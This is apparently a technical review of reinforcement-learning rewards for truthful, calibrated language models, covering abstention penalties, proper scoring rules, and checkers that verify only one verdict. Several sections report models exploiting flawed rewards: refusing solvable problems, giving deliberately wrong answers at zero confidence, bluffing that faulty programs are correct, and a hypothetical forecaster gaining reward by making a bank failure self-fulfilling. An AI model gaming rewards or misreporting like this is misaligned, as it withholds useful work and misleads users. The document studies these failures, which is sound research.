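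The two-valued reward produced the most right answers. Compared with the agent trained on that reward, the TruthRL agent abstained on an extra 23.8% of questions, giving 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer false ones. Only about one in six of the forgone guesses would have been right, so abstaining was worthwhile at L = 1, though it would not have been for a user who loses nothing from errors. Averaged over the four benchmarks with retrieval, the gap in right answers was wider, with 52.2% for the two-valued reward and 44.4% for TruthRL.

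Without retrieval, TruthRL also lowered accuracy compared with prompting. Llama's average share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, while false answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%. For Qwen2.5 7B, a similar model from Alibaba, right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and false ones from 61.4% to 12.9%. An agent without retrieval cannot look up facts it doesn't know, so most of the improvement has to come from abstaining.

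With Qwen and no retrieval, R-Tuning scored slightly higher than TruthRL on NaturalQuestions and MuSiQue. All the TruthRL agents also had negative truthfulness scores on MuSiQue, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The caution Llama learnt on CRAG did not fully carry over to these harder questions. It should have answered only when it had at least an even chance of being right, but without retrieval it answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% falsely, so only about a third of its answers were right.

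TruthRL's training carried over better than R-Tuning's to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The TruthRL agent abstained on 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training. The R-Tuning model had not learned when to say "I don't know" and abstained on 91.3%.

Having the agent generate new answers throughout training also seems to matter. Wei and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and the false-answer rate on CRAG stayed at 43.7%. Rebuilding the set after each round lowered the rate to 29.5% in the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. GRPO compares answers from the current agent, so its estimate of what the agent knows stays up to date.

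### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining while keeping L = 1. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.5, the agent abstained on another 9.7% of questions. Right answers fell by 6.1 percentage points and false ones by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers it gave up had been right. This fits the rule, under which the agent should give up answers whose chance of being right is between 50% and 75%. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the answers it gave up had been right, below the predicted range of 25% to 50%. The agent that lost reward for abstaining was therefore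 still making guesses that its reward did not justify.

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, because it gave the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts an abstention as 0 and an error as −1, so it favours the agent trained with those values. If an error instead loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, the agent that received 0.5 for abstaining scores 3.1, and the one that received 0 scores −1.6.

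Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a wider range of rewards with two small models. They used multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" to the four options. They again gave wrong answers a reward of −1.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / false / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / false / abstained |
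|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Granite abstained on every question when abstaining earned 0.3, while Qwen still answered most of them. Their different accuracies may explain this. If an agent cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, p is the same for every question, so it does best by always answering until the threshold passes its average accuracy, and always abstaining after that. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of questions right and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose from 0.375 to 0.5, passing Granite's accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above even the highest threshold.

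Granite could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, since it gave 15 right answers for every 6 wrong ones when abstaining earned 0. But with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, that behaviour would have earned about 0.32 per question, compared with 0.30 for abstaining on every question. The agent that always abstained was therefore very close to doing what its reward favoured, even though it was useless. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

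In another experiment, Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, where the untrained model almost never abstained. At that rate, only about one in 400 GRPO groups of eight responses would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, Granite got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and never abstained.

So that reinforcement learning would have some abstentions to reinforce, they first trained the model by imitation to say "I don't know" on questions it had answered wrongly. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, it abstained on 81.2% of questions, got 8.6% right and got 10.1% wrong. Its average reward was about −0.22 per question, far below the 0.32 of the agent that never abstained. The imitation training had made abstention so common that reinforcement learning did not bring back the answers the model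 had stopped giving.

After Granite was taught to abstain on randomly chosen questions, it abstained on 73% of the medical questions with a reward of 0, got 13% right and got 14% wrong. The answers it still gave were no more accurate than the untrained model's. Abstaining more is useful only if the agent abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, paid for abstention only when a question had no answer. They used questions about changing facts, such as "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967?" The actress was not married then, but GPT-4o named a husband. Their reward gives 1 for a correct "No Answer" and 0 for abstaining on a question that has one. An exactly right answer earns 2, and a wrong answer can earn something for sharing words with the right one. (All replies can earn another 0.5 for correct formatting.)

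This reward does not encourage an agent to admit ignorance. If the agent is sure that a question has an answer but does not know it, abstaining earns nothing and guessing might earn something. If we ignore credit for shared words, the agent should abstain only when the probability that the question has no answer is more than twice its chance of answering correctly. Compared with imitation alone, the training raised a small model's rate of recognising unanswerable questions by 20%, but Zhou and colleagues still found a risk of overconfidence.

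### Choosing the penalty

The right penalty depends on what users would lose from a wrong answer and gain from a right one. Both are relative to what would happen if the agent abstained:

L = (harm of a wrong answer compared with none) / (benefit of a right answer compared with none)

Suppose a farmer asks the weather reporter whether it rained overnight. If the reporter says "I don't know", the farmer drives ten minutes to check the gauge. A right answer saves those ten minutes, and a wrong one leads to work that leaves the farmer thirty minutes worse off than driving would have. Then L = 30/10 = 3, and the agent should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. If the drive took an hour and a wrong answer still left the farmer thirty minutes worse off than driving, L would be 0.5 and the threshold one third.

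Kalai and colleagues note that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The calculation shows that this ranking is consistent with every threshold between 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

Developers should also allow for errors by the checker. Suppose it accepts a share s of right answers and a share b of false ones at random. The agent's chance of approval is then ps + (1 − p)b, so to make the agent answer when p exceeds t, developers have to set the threshold in the reward to

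b + t(s − b)

The model judge described earlier accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones on MATH-500. Because it often rewards wrong guesses, it would lower an intended threshold of 0.5 to about 0.33. To get 0.5, developers would need to set L to 1.42 instead of 1. A checker that rejects many right answers raises the threshold. If it accepts only half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, then at L = 1 even an agent that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it. A penalty that is too high can also stop an agent from answering.

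One penalty will not suit every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does much less harm than a false capacity limit for a lift. Developers could vary L during training and state it in each question, so that the agent learns to adjust its threshold for answering. But users rarely say how much harm an error would do, so the agent would also need practice at judging this from context. Alternatively, it could state its confidence with each answer and let the user decide whether to rely on it, though that requires a different kind of reward.

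### How often deployed models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* uses 6,000 questions in six fields to test how well commercial models handle questions they cannot answer. Its main index runs from −100 to 100 and uses the same values as TruthRL. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, and an abstention counts as zero. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

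Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Wei and colleagues use the same term for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the rate for Wei and colleagues' Llama agent on CRAG fell from 85% to 45%, and the rates on SimpleQA were 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. Rates from different tests are not directly comparable, because the questions and the available documents differ.

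A model can lead the main index and still guess often. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13, mainly because it got more questions right than any other model, but The Decoder noted that hallucination rates remained high. The Decoder later reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the successor's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower and that it also led the firm's overall ranking of models. A capable model therefore need not guess as often as Gemini 3 Pro did. The figures do not show what caused the drop, because they cover finished products and not the rewards used to train them. A low rate also does not show how much a model knows, because a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero.

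Some prominent rankings have started to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, and gives another 5% to the share of unknown questions on which the model does not guess. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and guesses on half of the rest raises its expected score with another guess only if that guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

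## Rewarding accurate probabilities

An agent that either answers or abstains applies the same confidence threshold to all its users. Suppose the weather reporter thinks there is a 70% chance that it rained overnight. A farmer ten minutes from the gauge, who needs to be 75% sure, should go and look. A farmer an hour away, who needs to be only 33% sure, should rely on the reporter. If the reporter says "it rained", the nearby farmer may trust it too much. If it says "I don't know", the distant farmer makes a long and probably pointless drive. If it says "70% likely", both farmers can choose well.

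A stated probability only helps if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%. If the agent gives a 70% chance of rain tonight, one night's weather cannot show whether that number was accurate, so developers cannot mark probabilities right or wrong one at a time. They can instead use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster the best average score when it states the probability it actually believes.

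### Scoring a stated probability

Let p be the agent's real probability that its answer is right, and q the probability it states. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared error of the stated probability, so the penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.

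| Stated confidence | Brier penalty if right / wrong | Logarithmic penalty if right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 / 0.98 | 0.01 / 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 / 1 | 0 / infinite |

The agent is right with probability p, so its average Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's choice of q affects only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q = p, so the agent does best by stating the real probability. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% or 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. The logarithmic score has the same property, because its average penalty is lowest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives q = p.

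Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome (1 − q if the claim is true, q if it is false), an agent with p = 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% and only 0.30 by stating 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

The "real" probability depends on which cases the agent can tell apart. If the reports a reporter sees on many days look alike to it, and its answer is right on 70% of those days, 70% is the best probability it can state. A better-informed reporter might say 95% on some of the same days and 20% on others, and both reporters could be perfectly calibrated.

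### Adding a reward for being right

A proper scoring rule is not enough to train an agent to answer well. The leftover penalty, p(1 − p), is zero when p is 0, so an agent can get a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and rewarded it only for its Brier score. The model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

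They therefore proposed a reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from a reward for correctness. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

Its average is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An agent that states its real probability p of being right earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the agent also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the weather reporter gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each, "sunshine, 60%" earns an average of 0.36 and "fog, 20%" earns 0.04. "Sunshine, 100%" earns an average of 0.20, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing.

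Damani and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, found the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps. A calibration error of 0.37 means that stated confidence differed from accuracy by 37 percentage points on average.

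| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone made the model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than before. The new reward roughly halved the error on these questions, but the average gap of 21 points is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%.

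The improvement came mainly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues only told the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the error was 0.31. That reward only teaches the agent whether its confidence is above or below 50%, so it doesn't train the agent to distinguish 60% from 90%.

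A low calibration error can also mislead. An agent that is right 60% of the time and says "60%" after every answer has an error of zero, but its figures do not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness did no better than the 50% expected from chance, and the new reward raised the figure to 69%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the model trained only for correctness seemed well calibrated, but only because it claimed 85% to 100% confidence on everything and about 90% of its answers happened to be right.

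### What calibration costs in accuracy

In practice, this reward sometimes makes an agent less accurate, even though the best policy under it always gives the most likely answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems with this calibration reward and compared them with models trained for correctness alone. The calibration reward lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3 8B, from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On unfamiliar kinds of question, however, the Llama model trained with the calibration reward was slightly more accurate than the one trained for correctness alone (42.1% against 40.5%).

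Lee and Lee were testing a rival method, which also has the model state how sure it is of its reasoning and penalises confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This method recovered some of the loss, reaching 56.7% on the Llama model with slightly better calibration. These results do not contradict the proof, which describes the best possible policy, not how quickly training finds it. Learning two things from a single reward may slow the model's progress on each.

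Developers can avoid most of this conflict by training only the confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer, checked the answer, and then adjusted the probabilities with which the model would state each confidence from 0% to 100%. If πᵢ is the model's probability of stating i%, the penalty is

Σ πᵢ (c − i/100)²

This is the average Brier penalty over all 101 figures the model might have stated, so one answer gives feedback on every figure, whereas GRPO gives feedback only on the figures the model samples. Across five datasets, the average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. The penalty contains no reward for correctness, so it cannot teach a model to answer better.

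### How the logarithmic score rewards wrong answers

The logarithmic score is just as proper as the Brier score, and it might seem a better choice because it punishes confident errors more severely. But suppose developers put it in the Brier score's place, so that a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An agent that states its real probability then earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

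This is negative whenever p is below about 0.648. A deliberately wrong answer stated with near-zero confidence earns almost exactly 0, so the agent does better by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The problem arises when the penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness. Doubling the Brier penalty creates the same problem for p below 0.5, and shrinking the logarithmic penalty almost removes it. The table gives the average reward for an honest best answer. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 or very slightly less.

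| Chance of being right | Brier | Brier, doubled | Logarithmic | Logarithmic, multiplied by 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.04 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a simple test for this. It applies to proper scoring rules in which higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. Such a reward is safe if, when the stated confidence is near zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Damani and colleagues' reward passes, because both earn 0. The doubled Brier penalty fails, because a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0.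 The full logarithmic penalty also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

The logarithmic penalty multiplied by 1/ln 202 (about 0.19) passes the test for every confidence above 1/203. Tan and colleagues' models could not express a confidence below 1/202, so they could not give one in the unsafe range.

### Which rewards the models exploited

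Damani and colleagues first looked for the exploit in a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options, then either guessed the next draw or entered "−1", which never won. With the Brier penalty, it guessed right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic penalty, it entered "−1" with zero confidence almost every time and never won. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% with the Brier penalty, and showed no sign of giving wrong answers on purpose.

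Tan and colleagues found the exploit in ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on HotpotQA, on a harder version with two of the source texts removed at random, and on two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
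| Correctness only | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| With Brier penalty | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| With logarithmic penalty times 0.19 | 31.4% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

Training with the two rewards that pass the test gave nearly the same accuracy as training for correctness alone. The two that fail it eliminated accuracy on DeepMath and greatly reduced it on the modified HotpotQA, with the largest proportional drop on the hard questions. A developer who looked only at average accuracy on a mixed dataset could miss this, because gains on easy questions might hide that the model had stopped attempting hard ones.

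The theory is much worse at predicting when a model will find the exploit. On hard BigMath problems, where the model's chance of success was usually far below 65%, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, lost no accuracy under this penalty on the modified HotpotQA. Yet the doubled Brier penalty, which should be less dangerous, cut the same model's accuracy on the hard questions from 16.9% to 6.7%. Part of the difference may be that a model can only learn an exploit it sometimes tries, but Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

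Most of the "wrong answers" were refusals, which Tan and colleagues counted as wrong. In one set of eight attempts at the same question, the model trained with the doubled Brier penalty said "Unknown" or something similar six times with zero confidence, and guessed "Hog" twice with confidences of 60% and 70%. A developer who wanted the agent to abstain below 50% confidence might be happy with "Unknown", since the doubled Brier penalty sets that threshold in theory. But a made-up name with zero confidence would earn the same reward, and on DeepMath the model gave up on nearly every problem, including ones it could have solved.

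Passing the test does not guarantee good learning either. Another of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It passes, but a model trained with it solved only 22.6% of the medium DeepMath problems. This reward penalises confident wrong answers very heavily. Tan and colleagues suggest that such rewards at first favour an overconfident model's low-confidence answers. Those answers are more often wrong, so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

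The choice of safe reward also affects whether the model's remaining errors are overconfident or underconfident. On the modified HotpotQA, Gemma 4's average confidence was 59 points too high after training only for correctness, and 39 points too high with a safe reward that barely punishes overconfidence. With Damani and colleagues' reward, it was 6 points too low.

In several training runs, the developers asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, but the model settled on 10 for nearly every answer. It had probably taken 10 to be the top of the scale. In one case it named the right television production company, explained that the source stated this directly, and gave a confidence of 10. The misreading persisted for hundreds of steps because, at first, stating 10% earned more reward than the model's usual overconfident figures. Tan and colleagues repeated these runs and mostly did not see the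 problem again.

### Averaging over every threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to serve users with different thresholds by stating a threshold in each question. They trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems, drawing a threshold t at random for each problem and setting the penalty for errors to match. The model learnt to refuse more often, but t had almost no effect on its behaviour. It refused problems even when t was 0 and wrong answers carried no penalty.

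They then had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and calculated the score it would have received at every threshold t. The model answers if q is at least t and abstains otherwise. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the probability of being right is t.

If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally common, the model answers for a share q of them. For the rest it earns the average of 2t − 1 over the thresholds from q to 1, which contributes

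∫ (2t − 1) dt from q to 1 = q − q²

The total is therefore

right answer: q + q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q + q − q² = −q²

This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. With q = 0.7, for example, a right answer earns 0.70 + 0.21 = 0.91 and a wrong one earns −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. An agent would therefore earn correctness minus squared error, on average, if it served users whose thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

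The scale of the rewards at each threshold affects the averaged reward, though not when the agent should answer. If a right answer always earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), the same averaging gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues' model did badly on DeepMath with this reward. Its error penalties grow without limit as t approaches 1, so the most cautious users dominate the average.

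Wu and colleagues tested their method on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. They measured a smoothed version of the calibration error and, again, how often right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.56 | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B, averaged thresholds | 39.5% | 0.18 | 90% |
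| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 71% |

The small model was much less able than GPT-5 but better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though its training on mathematics gave it an advantage. On SimpleQA's factual questions, for which it had no such training, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 70% of the time, up from 56% before training. Wu and colleagues describe this as a transferable skill. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right and its calibration error was still 0.46, so a user who took its percentages literally would trust it far too much.

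Wu and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each step of a solution, although they could check only the final answer during training. They treated the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution, so the model got the most reward by giving the weakest step a low confidence. GPT-5 then judged whether each step was right. The trained model gave right steps higher confidence than wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 62% before training.

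### What a flat answer elicits

If an agent chooses from a finite list of answers without stating its confidence, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. Statisticians call this answer the *mode* of the agent's beliefs. The reward *elicits* the mode, meaning that an agent that maximises the reward will reveal it.

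For numerical answers, the way developers score errors determines which answer the reporter gives. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 40% chance of no rain, a 30% chance of 10 mm and a 30% chance of 20 mm. A reward for exact matches elicits 0 mm, the mode. A penalty equal to the size of the error elicits 10 mm, the median. A penalty equal to the squared error elicits 9 mm, the mean, even though the reporter is certain that this answer is false.

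Claudio Heinrich (2014) proved in *The Mode Functional Is Not Elicitable* that no reward can elicit the mode in general. The theorem concerns quantities on a continuous scale, where the mode is the peak of a probability curve. It does not apply to a finite list of possible answers, where the 1-or-0 reward does elicit the mode.

On a continuous scale, the chance of an exact match is zero, so developers have to accept answers within some tolerance. Suppose the reporter thinks there is a 10% chance that the temperature is between 12.0 and 12.1 °C, and a 90% chance that it is between 14 and 18 °C, with all values in each range equally likely. The probability density is highest between 12.0 and 12.1 °C. But if the developers accept errors of up to half a degree, "12.05" earns 0.10 on average and "16" earns 0.225, so the agent says 16. A tolerance of 0.05 degrees would fix this case, but the same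 problem would return with a narrower peak. The weather reporter's questions still have a finite list of possible answers, because instruments report rounded values.

Rewarding an agent for a single answer can also make it worse at mentioning alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3 8B to diagnose patients from short descriptions that fitted several illnesses. After training for a single right answer, the model often repeated itself when they sampled three diagnoses. They then trained it to list three different diagnoses at once, with a reward for each right one. Its score for correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 to 0.79, and it used 677 tokens instead of 1,191. However, the accuracy of its first diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%.

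In another version, the model also stated its confidence in each of its three diagnoses, and the reward included a penalty equal to the average squared error of those figures. In one answer, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. A doctor choosing which tests to order would find that more useful than the single answer "tuberculosis".

### Questions about the future

Developers can also train an agent on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, as long as they find out later. For example, they can ask the agent whether it will rain in Oslo on Friday and check the answer on Saturday. To avoid the wait, they can ask about past events whose outcomes the agent hasn't read. These events must have happened after the agent's training text ends, and any documents developers give the agent must date from before the outcome.

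In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions from a prediction market. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and better calibrated.

GRPO has a fault that matters more for forecasting questions than for mathematics. Suppose the reward is minus the Brier penalty, an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the agent samples two forecasts, 60% and 80%. Both are equally far from the true probability, so training should not favour either.

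| Outcome | Reward for "60%" | Reward for "80%" | Advantage of "80%", no division | Advantage of "80%", divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens (70%) | −0.16 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +1 |
| Does not happen (30%) | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Average | | | 0 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the large penalty for being wrong at 80% exactly balances the more frequent small gains. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size, so training favours the higher forecast because the event usually happens. The same is true of any two forecasts for this event, so training keeps pushing the agent towards 100%. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, report this kind of overconfidence in models trained with GRPO on uncertain outcomes. Damani and colleagues, following Turtel and colleagues, left out the division, as did Tan and colleagues.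 For developers who want accurate probabilities, this overconfidence is a stronger argument against dividing than the uneven weighting of easy and hard questions.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that honesty earns the highest expected reward assumes that p is fixed. But p may depend on q if people read the forecast and act on it. Suppose an agent publishes a probability q that a small bank will fail this month, and worried customers withdraw their money when q is high. Let the chance of failure be p = 0.15 + 0.8q.

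| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The only accurate forecast is 75%, and it has the highest penalty of the three. The agent earns the most by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, because the announcement makes failure almost certain. The advantage is even larger under Damani and colleagues' reward, where "the bank will fail" would earn 0.90 on average with a stated confidence of 100%, compared with 0.56 at 75%. The agent has this incentive even if it doesn't want the bank to fail, because both rewards are higher when the outcome is easier to predict, and its forecast can make the outcome easier to predict.

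An agent trained only on past events cannot increase its reward by influencing them, because its forecasts come too late. The incentive to influence events appears if developers keep training the agent on the results of forecasts that people have read. To remove this incentive, they could keep a random sample of forecasts secret until the outcomes are known, and calculate rewards from those alone. The agent would then do best by stating the bank's real chance of failing if nobody sees the forecast. That figure might no longer be accurate once the bank's customers could read it.

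## When only one of two answers can be checked

For some questions, a checker can confirm one answer but not the other. If an agent says a program is faulty and names an input on which it fails, a checker can confirm this by running the program on that input. If the agent says the program is correct, tests usually cannot confirm it. As Edsger Dijkstra said in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

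Developers who train an agent to judge programs have to reward it for saying "correct" as well as "faulty". Otherwise only "faulty" could earn a reward, and the agent would do best by calling every program faulty. But if they reward "correct" whenever a program passes their tests, they will also reward it for some faulty programs. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used the original tests to train a small model on these tasks. Of the 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the extended tests, about 48% were genuinely wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, worked with 1,046 contest programs that had passed the standard tests before other users found inputs that made them fail.

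Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study when a reward of this kind teaches an agent to call faulty programs correct. Three numbers matter most:

- b is the reward for the verdict that nobody checks ("correct").
- r is the reward for the other verdict ("faulty") when it comes with a proof that the checker accepts.
- p is the share of attempted proofs that the checker accepts.

On a faulty program, saying "correct" is a *bluff*, which always earns b. Saying "faulty" and offering an input meant to break the program is an *attempt*, which earns r if the input does break it and nothing otherwise.

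### When a bluff earns more than an attempt

An attempt earns pr on average, so bluffing earns more when b is greater than pr. Suppose that b = 0.6 and that three quarters of the agent's attempts succeed. In a GRPO group of eight answers about one faulty program, four are bluffs and four are attempts, of which three succeed. These are the advantages without division by the standard deviation:

| Reward for a proven fault, r | Group mean | Each bluff | Each successful attempt | The failed attempt | Average attempt |
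|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.525 | +0.075 | +0.075 | −0.525 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 0.675 | −0.075 | +0.325 | −0.675 | +0.075 |

With r = 0.6, training makes bluffs more common, although most attempts succeed. With r = 1, it makes attempts more common. In a group of n answers with k bluffs, the average advantage of a bluff is

(n − k)/n × (b − pr)

The mix of answers affects the size of this number but not its sign. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predict, as a baseline, that the agent will keep reporting faults if pr/b is above 1 and learn to bluff if it is below 1. This is Chow's rule for abstention with the roles reversed, since the safe option is now the false statement.

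Dividing by the standard deviation would move the threshold. If r is only slightly above b, a group whose attempts all succeed contains two nearly equal rewards, so the division greatly enlarges the attempts' small advantage. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, for one of their models, the threshold would drop from about 1 to 0.77, where r equals b. They left out the division in all their experiments, so nobody has tested this figure.

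### The pull of the correct programs

The comparison of pr with b applies only to faulty programs. On a correct program, the verdict "correct" earns b and "faulty" earns nothing, so training makes the agent say "correct" more often. Some of this change carries over to faulty programs, because the same network judges both.

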